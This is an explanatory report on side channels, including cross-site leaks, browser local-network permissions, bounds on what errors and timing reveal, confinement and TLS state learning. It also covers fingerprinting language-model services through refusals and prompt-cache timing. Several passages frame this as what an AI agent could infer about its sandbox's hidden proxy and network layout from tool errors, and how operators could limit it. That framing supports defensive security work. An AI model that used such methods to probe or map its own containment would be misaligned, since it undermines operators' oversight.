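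MITRE lists this kind of weakness as CWE-203, "Observable Discrepancy". The padding oracles in the previous section are another example. Fixing the login page starts with sending the same message in both cases, but the reply times can still differ. Websites normally check passwords with a deliberately slow calculation, and a program that skips this step for unknown addresses will reject them sooner. The program should do the slow calculation whether or not the account exists.

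The forms for registering and for resetting a password need the same treatment, since a message such as "this address is already in use" also reveals that an account exists. A site can instead reply to every request that it has e-mailed instructions if an account exists. Honest users who mistype an address will then wait for a message that never arrives. A clinic should probably accept that inconvenience, but a site that already publishes its members' names gains little from the precaution.

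OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, added the category "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to its 2025 list of the ten main risks to web applications. The category covers 24 weaknesses from MITRE's catalogue, including error messages that expose sensitive information (CWE-209) and "failing open", in which a program lets a request through because the check that should have stopped it crashed. Both often occur because programmers planned carefully for the normal case and gave less thought to failures.

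### The web browser inside a private network

Web browsers were running untrusted code inside private networks long before AI agents existed. Opening a web page usually runs the page author's JavaScript on a computer that may be behind a home router or company firewall. The firewall would stop the author from connecting to the printer or the internal website, but the browser is already inside the network.

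Browsers confine this code to a sandbox. Under the same-origin policy, code from one website generally can't read data from another. But it can send many kinds of request to other sites, since web pages routinely include images and scripts from elsewhere. It can also observe whether an image loaded and how long the attempt took. A malicious page could therefore request images from likely internal addresses and interpret the results like the connection outcomes described above. A quick error suggested that a machine had refused the connection, while a long wait suggested that nothing had answered. An image that loaded could identify the device's maker.

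Hubert Chao, a Chrome engineer, wrote that public websites could probe a user's local network in this way and use the browser as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who has none. He gave the example of a website that uses a visitor's browser to attack a printer with a known flaw. Malicious sites have also used such access to track people and look for vulnerable devices, according to Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*.

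Some well-known businesses did something similar for less sinister reasons. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026) describes a survey by Kuchhal and colleagues that found 116 of the 100,000 most popular sites making requests to visitors' own computers or local networks in 2020, and 90 in 2021. Some requests were left over from software development. Others came from services that looked for signs of fraud or automated browsing, or from sites trying to contact their own apps. eBay's pages, for instance, checked whether the visitor's computer was running remote-control software, which can be a sign that a criminal is operating it. Visitors had no easy way to notice or refuse these requests.

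### Leaks from one website to another

The same technique can reveal what a person does on public websites. When a browser requests a page, it may send the cookie that identifies the user, so the site's reply can depend on whether that person has logged in. Code from another site can't read the reply, but it may be able to detect a side effect. Researchers call this a cross-site leak, or XS-Leak.

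One example was GitLab, which companies use to develop software. Its login page contained three frames (embedded pages), and its profile page contained none. A page from another site could open GitLab in a new window and count the frames, which browsers allowed. If there were none, the visitor was logged in and probably worked for the company. In another case, reported in 2019, Google Mail displayed an image only when a search of the user's messages found something. A malicious page could start a search and then check whether the browser had stored the image, to learn whether the person had received a message containing, say, "drug counseling".

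*XSinator.com* (Knittel, Mainka and colleagues, 2021), which describes both cases, gave the first formal definition of an XS-Leak. It defines the leak as a function with three inputs: a web address whose response depends on the user's state, a method of loading it from another site, and a method of observing the effect. The output is one bit, such as "logged in" or "not logged in". In the paper's test, a program chooses one of two states at random, and the attacker wins by identifying it. An attacker who repeats the attack with different questions can recover an e-mail's subject line one letter at a time, much as Vaudenay's attack recovered a message one byte at a time.

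The researchers sorted the differences an attacker can detect into five groups: the status code (including codes for server faults and failed logins), redirects to another page, the page's content, the headers sent with it, and its use of particular browser features. They searched these groups systematically and found 14 new leaks, which brought the total to 34. They then tested 56 combinations of browser and operating system and found leaks in all the major browser families. Browsers built on the same engine (the core software that loads and displays pages) behaved identically, so a leak in Chrome also affected Edge and Opera.

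In these tests, the attacker could design both the malicious page and the target page. Real attackers cannot design the target page, so the result shows which leaks browsers permitted but not how many websites were exposed.

*The Leaky Web* (Rautenstrauch, Pellegrino and Stock, 2023) automated the search for browser leaks. The researchers combined 20 ways of loading a page with 34 ways of observing the result and tried each combination on 359,424 different server responses. If any two responses led to different observations, they counted the combination as a leaking channel. They found 280 such channels in the engines of Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome), Firefox and Safari. Many were variations of leaks that browser makers were supposed to have fixed, including one that used the error details of failed audio or video files. The researchers attributed the incomplete fixes partly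 to the habit of checking only the exact case reported.

Rautenstrauch and colleagues also tested real websites, because not every channel is dangerous. Of the 10,000 most popular sites, at least 15% let another site discover whether a person had visited them before, and at least 34% revealed whether the person had accepted their cookies. The researchers could also detect a logged-in user on 77 of 100 leading sites, a small sample limited to sites where they had managed to create accounts and log in. Braun's *Modern solutions against cross-site attacks* cites another study that could easily detect logins on 20 of the top 50 web pages. The two studies used different samples and methods, so their results do not establish a trend, but both suggest that the problem is common.

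### Less informative errors and blocked ports

Browser makers have tried to remove these signals one by one, and an early measure was to hide the details of errors. If a page's request to another site fails, the page's code typically receives only a general network error, which does not show whether the name lookup failed, the connection was refused or there was no response. If a script from another site crashes, the code usually receives only a notice that there was a script error. This hides the most revealing text, but the code can still time the failure, as attackers did with TLS.

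Browsers also refuse to connect to certain ports that web pages have no good reason to use, such as those for sending e-mail. They blocked more ports in 2025, after researchers disclosed that tracking code from Meta and the Russian company Yandex had been passing information from web pages to the companies' apps on the same phone. This affected hundreds of millions of Android users and worked even in private browsing mode. Both companies stopped soon after the disclosure, and Chrome and Firefox blocked the ports involved, according to van Ieperen. Such blocks stop a known abuse on those ports, but other software can use different ones.

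Websites can also protect themselves by rejecting suspicious requests from other sites. Since 2019, browsers have been adding labels to requests, called Fetch Metadata, that indicate whether a request came from another site and what the browser will use the response for. A server can use these labels to decide what to reject. It should do so before it processes any data or checks who the user is, so that the time the rejection takes reveals nothing about the user. Authenticated encryption follows the same principle. Defenses inside the browser, by contrast, often act only after the server has prepared its response, and they can leave a timing difference.

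All major browsers now send these labels, but Bernardo, Ploner and colleagues (2026) found in *Fetch Me If You Can* that only 0.23% of the million most popular websites had policies that use them. Technical difficulty does not seem to be the main obstacle. When Google introduced such a policy on more than 500 of its services, only 3% of the addresses that receive requests needed an exemption. However, the usual policy still admits ordinary links from other sites, which some leaks can exploit. Blocking those links too would stop people from reaching the site through a search engine. The labels also don't help much if an attacker has taken over another part of the same site.

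New browser leaks continue to appear. Red Hat (2026) lists one that Google fixed in Chrome 148 in May, and Red Hat's *Bug 2509004 (CVE-2026-17907)* (2026) describes another, fixed in Chrome 151 in July. Both let a specially written page obtain data from another site through a side channel. Chrome's developers rated the first medium severity and the second low.

### Asking the user before a page reaches the local network

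Opaque errors and port lists don't stop a page from sending requests into the user's private network. Browser makers are now restricting those requests.

Google's first attempt, Private Network Access, required the browser to get permission from a device, such as a printer, before a public website could contact it. The browser would send the device a request and wait for a reply granting access. This caused compatibility problems because many devices had no software for replying. It also offered no protection when the website and the receiving program were working together, as in the Meta and Yandex case, because the program could grant access itself.

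The replacement, Local Network Access, requires the user's permission before a public website can reach a local or loopback address. MDN's guide for web developers, *Local network access*, explains the three groups of addresses. Public addresses lead to the same machine from anywhere on the internet, local addresses have a meaning only within one network, and loopback addresses lead back to the user's own device. The browser asks for permission much as it does for the camera, and the request fails if the user declines. Google (2025) said the change was meant to protect routers and other devices from forged requests and to make it harder for websites to fingerprint the user's local network.

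Chrome users could try the permission from version 138, in June 2025, and it became standard in version 142 that autumn. At first it did not cover WebSockets, which keep a connection open so that a site and a device can exchange messages continuously. Version 147 added them in the spring of 2026, as Chromium's *Intent to Ship* had announced. Chrome 154 extends the permission to Background Fetch, which continues downloads after the user has left the page. Chrome Platform Status' *Network / Connectivity* explains that sites could otherwise have used Background Fetch to avoid the permission check.

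Firefox followed more gradually. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a desktop rollout from version 151 to version 153, with Android to come later. CyberInsider reports that the protection has been on by default for desktop users since version 153 and that Mozilla has since extended it to WebSockets. Apple has said it intends to support the standard, but Visualware, which makes network-testing software, noted in April 2026 that Safari did not yet enforce the restrictions.

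*Local Network Access*, a draft standard from WICG, a community group for new web features, has browsers check the permission after they connect to the device but before they send the request. An open proposal would move the check before the connection. Chrome applies the rules only to pages from the public internet, so a page from the local network, such as a hotel's Wi-Fi login page, can still probe programs on the visitor's computer. If a user allows a site to reach devices at home and later connects to an office network, the same permission could apply to different machines there.

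The permission check can itself reveal infrastructure. If a browser fetches a public website through a proxy on the local network, Chrome treats the website as local and lets it contact other local addresses without a permission prompt. If the website can do this, its operator learns that the visitor uses a proxy. WICG expects this to be rare and considers it acceptable because websites previously had unrestricted access to local addresses.

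A larger uncertainty is how people will respond to the prompts. Some will appear for good reasons, such as when a printer company's support page tries to read an error report from a printer. But van Ieperen's survey of 45,000 websites found many local requests that came from bot detection or developers' mistakes, and users who see prompts for no apparent reason may get used to allowing them all. WICG therefore advises manufacturers to build routers and other devices that can reject forged requests without relying on the browser.

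## How much can be learned from each failure?

A tool call with k distinguishable outcomes gives at most log₂ k bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A tool that reports only success or failure gives at most one bit per call. A tool that can reply "done", "not found" or "forbidden", or time out, has four outcomes and gives at most two bits.

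Suppose an agent doesn't know six facts about its sandbox's network, such as whether there is a proxy, and each has two equally likely answers. There are then 2⁶ = 64 possible layouts. If each call has k possible outcomes, n calls can produce at most kⁿ different series of replies. The agent can identify the layout with certainty only if each layout produces a different series, so kⁿ must be at least 64. That takes at least six calls with two outcomes each (2⁶ = 64) or three calls with four outcomes each (4³ = 64). In general, identifying one of N equally likely layouts with certainty takes at least log N / log k calls.

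No strategy can beat this bound, but a caller may need many more calls. Reaching the bound requires calls that divide the remaining candidates evenly, which the available tools may not allow. If each call can test only one layout, finding the right one takes up to 63 calls, and about 32 on average.

### Choosing the next question

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) describes an attack as a tree of queries. Each query divides the possible secrets into groups, and all the secrets in a group would produce the same reply. The reply reveals which group contains the actual secret, and the attacker uses that to choose the next query.

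In a small example, the secret is one of four keys, and the attacker has three possible queries. The first separates key 1 from the rest, the second separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the third separates key 4 from the rest. An attacker who starts with the second query can find any key in two steps, by then testing for key 1 if the secret is key 1 or 2, or for key 4 if it is key 3 or 4. An attacker who had to choose all the queries in advance would need all three. Agents can normally choose each query based on earlier results.

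In this model, the secret stays the same, and the attacker knows exactly how the system produces its replies and has unlimited computing power. These assumptions make it a worst case for the defender. Real agents often have to guess how a proxy or firewall works, and they can draw wrong conclusions from the errors it returns.

The 64 layouts in the example were equally likely, but real ones are not, because many operators use the same software with its default settings. Suppose one common layout has a probability of 50% and the other 63 share the rest equally. Köpf and Basin used several measures of uncertainty, which give quite different impressions of this case:

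| Measure | 64 equally likely layouts | One layout at 50%, 63 sharing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy: average information needed to identify the layout | 6 bits | About 4 bits |
| Guessing entropy: average number of guesses, trying the likeliest first | 32.5 | 17 |
| Marginal guesswork: guesses needed for a 50% chance of success | 32 | 1 |

With the common layout, an agent that knows the usual defaults can be right half the time before making any calls. A defender who looked only at the entropy might think the layout was still fairly well hidden.

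### Rare errors and long messages

Replies can also differ in how much information they provide. Suppose a call fails in only one of 64 equally likely layouts. A failure identifies the layout, which provides six bits, but a success rules out only one layout and provides about 0.02 bits. The average is about 0.12 bits per call, far below the one-bit maximum for two outcomes. Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA needed around a million messages largely because the more informative reply was rare.

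Error messages written in ordinary language can reveal much more, because many different messages are possible. If an error includes a machine's name, and 1,024 names are equally likely, the name provides ten bits of information. An error that described the network layout would end the search after one call.

An error message reveals information about the layout only if it varies with the layout, so a one-letter difference can provide a full bit while a page of text that is identical under every layout provides none. To limit what a call reveals, an operator has to count every combination of signals that the caller can distinguish. For example, four error messages that can each arrive quickly or slowly make eight outcomes, or up to three bits.

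### Noise and repetition

If a yes-or-no reply is wrong 10% of the time, at random, the caller's uncertainty about whether a particular reply is wrong is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Each reply therefore carries at most about 0.53 bits instead of one. For a caller who wants to be nearly certain which of the 64 layouts is right, the bound rises from six calls to 6 / 0.53, or about 11.3.

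Getting close to that bound takes elaborate methods that work best on long series of questions. A simpler method is to ask each of the six questions several times and accept the majority answer:

| Times the caller asks each question | Total calls | Chance that at least one of the six answers is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 47% |
| 3 | 18 | 16% |
| 5 | 30 | 5% |
| 7 | 42 | 1.6% |

So even this crude method gets a fairly reliable answer from about 40 calls. As with repeated timeouts, it works only if the mistakes are independent.

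Timing works similarly. The signal is the gap between two average times, and the noise is the ordinary variation in delays. Averaging n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so halving the noise in the average takes four times as many measurements. The number of measurements needed to detect the gap therefore grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gap.

For example, suppose a blocked request takes one millisecond longer than a permitted one, while delays vary with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. A caller who knows both average times needs about 1,500 measurements to tell the two cases apart with a 2.5% chance of error. If the standard deviation rises to 20 milliseconds, the caller needs about 6,000.

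An operator could add a random delay of between 0 and 350 milliseconds to every reply. This would raise the number of measurements needed to detect the gap roughly a hundredfold, to nearly 160,000, but would make honest users wait an extra 175 milliseconds on average. If the operator also limited callers to one request per second, the measurements would take almost two days, so the delay and the limit work better together than either does alone. Making every reply take the same time would remove the gap, but every reply would have to be as slow as the slowest.

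*Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (Backes and Köpf, 2008) showed the same limitation in message blinding, the common countermeasure against timing attacks on cryptography. Blinding combines each message with a random value before the secret calculation, so the attacker doesn't know what the device is working on. This slows the leak, but the paper showed that all the information still leaks eventually.

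### Lampson's confinement problem

An operator can count the outcomes only after finding every way a program can exchange information with its surroundings. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) explains why this is hard. The confinement problem is how a customer who runs someone else's program on private data can stop it from passing the data to the program's owner.

Some of the routes he listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. Another uses only the error that many systems return when one program tries to open a file for writing while another is reading it. A confined program that may only read a file can therefore send a bit by holding the file open or leaving it closed. A second program learns the bit by trying to open the file for writing and checking whether the attempt fails.

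Lampson divided the routes into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** use anything the system stores that one program can change and another can read, including the state of a file lock.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the customer's bill, in which it could hide a few bits of data.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program can observe the changes in speed.

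The last of these is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get data through reliably as long as the effect on the system's speed is not zero, though the data may travel very slowly.

His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. This would stop leaks, but he considered it quite impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. A confined program can instead call programs that the customer trusts, or other programs under the same confinement. The customer must also determine everything the program can put into its legitimate and covert channels, and the operating system must enforce those choices. It might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity to hide the program's behavior. If this degrades performance too much, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

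File locks have a solution with less overhead. When someone wants to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system can give the confined program its own copy, so the writer gets no error to observe.

These remedies depend on a trustworthy operating system and a complete list of channels. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and said his own list covered only those he had been able to think of.

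He was concerned with information leaving a confined program. An agent that discovers hidden infrastructure receives information from outside, but it can use some of the same channels. If a sandbox shares a file lock or a processor with other programs, code inside the sandbox may be able to observe those programs as well as signal to them.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) precisely defines what it means for no information to leak. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. The definition can apply in either direction.

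A test of this deletes all the first group's commands from a sequence that the system's users might issue. Every member of the second group must see exactly the same output as with the full sequence. If w is the full sequence and P(w) is the sequence after the deletions, then output(w, u) = output(P(w), u) for every user u in the second group. The equation must hold for every possible sequence, so passing a few thousand tests doesn't prove that it does.

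The definition can also apply to particular commands. In one of their examples, a file does not exist at the start, and the commands for creating, changing and deleting it must not interfere with a certain user. The system will then always return a "not found" error to this user, even after someone has created the file. Since only one outcome is possible, the user learns log₂ 1 = 0 bits from the error about what others have done.

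A sandbox would satisfy this definition if changes to the hidden infrastructure never affected what the agent saw. But few useful tools could meet this requirement. A tool that fetches web pages, for example, has to return something different when a website goes down. Goguen and Meseguer's policies can allow for this by letting two groups communicate only through a specified set of commands. An operator could similarly let the outside network affect the agent only through the proxy's replies, and keep the number of different replies small.

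SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, says noninterference has been quite successful as a foundation for military security policies and for checking whether software follows them. But the proofs depend on an accurate model of the system. Goguen and Meseguer used a deterministic machine, which always responds the same way to the same sequence of commands, and assumed that its defined outputs include everything the system reveals to a user. If the model leaves out response times, a system can satisfy the definition and still leak information through timing.

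They also excluded what a user can infer by combining pieces of permitted information. This exclusion matters a lot for agents, because an agent may read hundreds of harmless-looking errors during one task.

### What a program reveals by stopping

Ordinary programs can hang or crash, which makes noninterference harder to enforce. A program might finish for some values of a secret and run forever for others. Many tools that check software for leaks ignore this, because banning every loop that depends on a secret would rule out too many useful programs. Researchers often justified this by arguing that such a program leaks at most one bit, since it either finishes or doesn't.

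In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008), Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed that this argument fails if the program produces output as it runs. Their counterexample counts upwards, publishes each number, and hangs when it reaches the secret, so the last number published is the secret. Crashing instead of hanging would reveal it just as well. The checking tools accept the program because the numbers don't depend on the secret and the hanging loop publishes nothing.

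In an experiment on a 3 GHz processor, a program of this kind leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. The researchers estimated that, at that rate, leaking a credit card number with 15 unknown digits (about 50 bits) would take about 18.5 days, and leaking a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible.

They also proved that a program that passes such a check can't do fundamentally better than counting. An observer who watches for up to t outputs can see at most t + 1 different results, because the program either stops before one of those outputs or produces all of them. The observer therefore learns at most log₂(t + 1) bits. If the secret has N bits and all its values are equally likely, the chance of guessing it correctly is at most (t + 1) / 2ᴺ. Each additional bit in the secret doubles the time needed to find it.

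The proof assumes a deterministic program and an observer who sees a single run, knows the program, and can recognise when it has hung. It does not cover the time between outputs.

This limit protects encryption keys far better than it protects hidden infrastructure. A port number has only 65,536 possible values, and the earlier example has only 64 possible layouts, so counting through them is quick. The limit also disappears if a caller can run the program repeatedly with different inputs, and agents can usually call a tool many times. One run could hang or finish depending on the first bit of the secret, the next depending on the second, and so on, so 32 runs would reveal all 32 bits.

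Stricter checks can block these leaks, but they reject more legitimate programs. According to Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, untrusted code needs the strict checks because of the harm it could do, while lenient checks are more practical for code that its users trust not to exploit the leak. They worked on a compromise for systems that contain both kinds of code. Code that an agent writes or downloads should probably count as untrusted, since the operator has not seen it before it runs.

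### Reconstructing a service from its replies

Many services change as people use them, so the same call can get a different reply the second time. Suppose a login service replies "wrong password" to the first three failed attempts and "account locked" to every later attempt. Its reply depends on its state, here the number of failures so far. Engineers describe such a service as a state machine, which specifies the reply and the next state for each combination of current state and input.

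In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, a method for reconstructing a hidden state machine from its replies. The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe the two kinds of query a learner can make. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular sequence of inputs. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a complete model of the machine is correct. If the model is wrong, the learner receives a counterexample, a sequence on which the model and the machine disagree.

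The method tries the same inputs after different histories. If the replies differ, the histories must have left the machine in different states. With the login service, three more failed attempts get three "wrong password" errors if there were no earlier failures, but the third gets "account locked" if there was already one. No failures and one failure are therefore different states, even though the next failed attempt gets the same reply in both. The learner keeps adding states until its model fits all the replies so far, then proposes the model and uses any counterexample to improve it.

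Angluin proved that the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power, such as the square or the cube, and is far slower than repeated doubling. Membership queries alone are never enough, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of replies. For example, someone who tried only three wrong passwords would conclude that the login service had one state and never locked anyone out.

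A real server can't confirm that a model of it is correct, so researchers run many tests in place of equivalence queries. If they assume a maximum number of states, they can choose tests that will expose any error in the model. If the server has more states than that, the tests may miss some of its behavior.

### Finding flaws in TLS software

De Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, used a version of L* to test nine implementations of TLS. Their software sent messages in many orders, including ones the protocol forbids, and recorded the replies. It counted error alerts, closed connections and timeouts as replies. The researchers didn't need the source code, but they did need a program that could produce valid TLS messages and reset the server between tests.

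The resulting server models had between 6 and 16 states. Most took less than an hour to learn, and the longest took a little over eight hours. For one version of GnuTLS, the software made 456 membership queries and then ran 1,347 tests for counterexamples, so about three-quarters of the queries and tests were used to check the model.

Once a server has closed a connection, every later message gets the same result, so the researchers skipped those messages. In a larger test of GnuTLS, this reduced the number of checks from 68,578 to 4,126 and the running time from over four hours to 27 minutes. A server that closes the connection after an error reveals nothing more on that connection, but its state machine becomes quicker to learn. RSA BSAFE for C, which left connections open at the end of the protocol, took the longest.

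To find flaws, de Ruiter and Poll looked for states and paths that should not have existed. They found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations:

- **GnuTLS** had an extra set of states that always ended in an "internal error" alert. A keep-alive message during the handshake erased the record that both sides use to check for tampering. An attacker would have had to make both sides erase their records at the same time, which might be hard. The developers fixed the flaw in the next version.
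- **Java's TLS library** had a second path to a completed connection, on which the server accepted unencrypted data. Another research team found the same flaw independently, and Oracle fixed it in January 2015.
- **OpenSSL** could begin using the same encryption keys in both directions. The clue was an alert that usually indicates a wrong key. The developers fixed this flaw too.

The software produced the models, but people had to work out which oddities were dangerous. The method would have missed Heartbleed, a serious flaw disclosed in 2014, because the mistake was in how OpenSSL handled the contents of a message rather than the order of messages. It would also miss a back door that opened only after someone had sent the same message 100 times.

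Every server implementation had a different model, so the models could serve as fingerprints. Many of the differences were in the error messages, which the TLS standards leave partly to developers. De Ruiter and Poll thought this variety was perhaps useful for debugging but probably not in everyday use. They preferred designs in which any deviation from the expected sequence leads to the same error state, ideally with the same error code. RSA BSAFE for Java came closest, with six states and nearly always the same alert. Janssen (2021), in *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning*, later developed the fingerprinting idea into a method for identifying servers, using models of more than 200 versions of two major TLS implementations.

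These tests used software that the researchers controlled. On the internet, a busy server may reply late, and a load balancer (a machine that distributes requests among several servers) may send identical requests to servers running different software. Maehren, Erinola and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*, dealt with inconsistent replies by repeating the query seven times and accepting the most common answer. They also based each server's time limit on how quickly it had responded in an earlier scan.

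The researchers began with 7,337 domains from programs that invite security research and obtained 1,304 models. Eleven domains let a client bypass the check for tampering with the handshake, a flaw the researchers traced to Citrix NetScaler, a commercial networking product. Two others had padding oracles, the first anyone had detected by learning a server's state machine.

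## What can outsiders learn from the errors and delays of AI services?

Someone who uses an AI service usually sees only a text box or a programming interface. Behind it are a model, the computers that run it, often some private data, and rules about what the system may do. An outsider can try to learn about all of these by sending input, comparing and timing the replies, and noticing when nothing happens. Researchers have tested some of these leaks on commercial services and others only in the laboratory or on paper:

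| What an outsider may learn | Signal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | Wording of answers and refusals | Simulated applications and 24 commercial endpoints |
| Whether another customer recently sent the same text | Time until the answer begins | 17 commercial providers |
| Private data that an agent handles | Visible outputs, including tool results | Laboratory systems |
| Private data that an agent handles | Whether the agent continues or stops | Analysis of designs, without measurements |
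| Rules that limit an agent | Detail of refusals | Analysis of designs, without measurements |

### Identifying the model behind an application

Many applications don't disclose which language model they use. Attackers want to know because an attack tailored to one model version usually works better on that version than a general attack does. If the model is free to download, they can also prepare the attack on their own copy, where the application's operator can't see them.

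Asking a model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that few models identified themselves correctly and that several named a competitor's model, usually because their developers had trained them on that model's outputs. A developer can also instruct a model to give a false name. But a wrong answer is still a clue if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini, for example, identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models identified themselves as Phi.

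Like the network scanner Nmap, after which it is named, LLMmap sends queries to a target and identifies it from the replies, in this case to find out which model an application uses. A good query gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model in different applications. Useful queries included questions about a model's origin, ethical questions, text in a mixture of languages, and harmful requests. Most models refuse harmful requests, and Pasquini and colleagues compare the refusals to error messages. The wording of a refusal can be specific to one model version, and an application's own instructions to the model hardly change it.

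The researchers started with about 50 questions and chose eight that worked well together. They asked 42 model versions these questions in simulated applications with varying instructions and settings, then trained a small classifier on the answers. In tests with instructions not included in its training data, the classifier identified the right version 95.3% of the time. Three questions were enough for about 90% accuracy. Identifying one of 42 equally likely versions takes about 5.4 bits of information, which three written answers can provide but three yes-or-no replies cannot.

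The classifier was least accurate on one of Meta's Llama 3 models, which it often confused with another company's modified version of the same model. The researchers also built a version that can add new models to its database without retraining, and it recognised models outside its training data 81.2% of the time. Tracing a modified model to its origin is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap for this, and the tool ranked the right parent model first in only 5 of 22 cases.

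### Checking what resellers sell

Customers can use the same technique to check that they are getting the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied LLMmap to unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell it. Of the 24 endpoints they tested (eight models from each of three resellers), 11 failed the identity check. For instance, the answers that two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

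The researchers also ran the check on six endpoints they had set up themselves. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly failed honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. They may explain some, because in four cases the answers matched a more expensive model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity but does not prove it.

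Passing the check didn't guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers but answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers reduced the model's thinking budget to save money.

Delays also hinted at what was behind the resellers' endpoints. In 35% of 48 comparisons, the resellers' response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with resellers switching between models or retrying failed requests, although an overloaded server could produce the same pattern.

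### Why hiding the model is hard

An operator can search outgoing answers for the model's name or typical refusal phrases and replace any answer that contains them. Pasquini and colleagues tried two replacements, a fixed sentence and an answer from a randomly chosen model. Both cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The other model's answer worked better because it misled the classifier instead of only withholding information.

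But when the researchers switched to questions that did not trigger the filter, most of the accuracy came back. They also tried 30 ordinary tasks, such as summarising a paragraph, which a filter can't block without making the application useless. These eventually reached about 90% accuracy.

In principle, operating systems are easier to disguise than language models, because their developers could agree on the same network defaults without changing what the systems do for users. A language model's answers are its product, so changing them enough to hide the model also changes what customers get. Pasquini and colleagues think a complete defense is unlikely, so an operator should not rely on the model's identity staying secret.

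### Fast answers and shared caches

A model has to process a whole prompt before it can answer, which takes time if the prompt is long. Many services save this work in a cache and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same words, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, an unusually fast answer can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 for caches shared between accounts. Each test sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then timed the response when another account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. For comparison, it also timed responses to completely new random prompts. Without a shared cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution.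 The study collected 250 times of each kind and reported caching only if a difference as large as the one observed had less than about a one in 100 million chance of arising without it.

They began with a single account, then two users in the same organisation, and finally unrelated customers. Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of these, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Perplexity, shared a cache among unrelated customers. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. For its chat model GPT-4o mini, OpenAI shared the cache only within an organisation, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 Haiku. Both companies documented this.

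In most of the services with caching, the test could detect it after only one earlier request. Even the largest tests cost less than nine dollars each.

An attacker could use this to check a guess, such as whether someone had recently submitted a particular confidential document. The guess has to match a long stretch of text from the beginning. With short prompts or short matches, the researchers' accuracy fell to chance.

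Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), because the time saved by one more matching token was too small to detect reliably. The attacks on TLS overcame similar noise by repeating measurements. Repetition is difficult here because the attacker's first attempt puts the guessed text into the cache, so later attempts may be fast even if the guess was wrong. Song and colleagues had reconstructed prompts in a 2024 simulation, but they could clear the cache at will, had no network delays, and still needed more than 200 measurements per token. Gu and colleagues doubted that prompt reconstruction threatened real services at the time, but warned that prompts built from a known template, with blanks for personal details, might be easier to attack.

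The researchers also concluded from the timings that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without looking at later ones, which the company had not published. The timings indicated that the service reused work between prompts that began the same but ended differently, which is possible only if the model works this way. Nearly all chat models do, but embedding models may not. Separate caches for each customer would not prevent this leak, because an outsider can find it with one account.

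### What providers changed

Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

Giving each user a separate cache stops outsiders from learning about other people's prompts. Gu and colleagues expected this to preserve much of the benefit of caching, since different users seldom send the same long text. A provider can also delay fast answers so that they take as long as slow ones. Customers then lose the extra speed, but the provider still saves computing time.

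*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that by May 2026 most providers kept separate caches for each account or organisation. Two programs for running models, vLLM (*Mirage*, 2026) and SGLang (*Isonomy*, 2026), support "cache salts", values that keep one group of requests from reusing another group's cached work. *Mirage* and *Isonomy* also propose further defenses, and the one in *Isonomy* is meant to isolate every request while keeping nearly all the speed of a shared cache.

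Separate caches may not help customers who reach a provider through a gateway such as OpenRouter. The gateway can send many customers' requests under its own credentials, so the provider may treat those customers as one organisation. Fahey investigated whether this restores the cache sharing that the provider meant to prevent.

*KeyPooling* (2026) examined the same risk in relay services, mainly by using the amount of cached input that providers report to their customers. This figure contains no network noise, so delaying fast answers would not hide it. Gu and colleagues had earlier been unable to detect caching at DeepSeek from response times, but they used the reported figure to confirm both that caching occurred and that each user had a separate cache.

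### When an agent stops halfway

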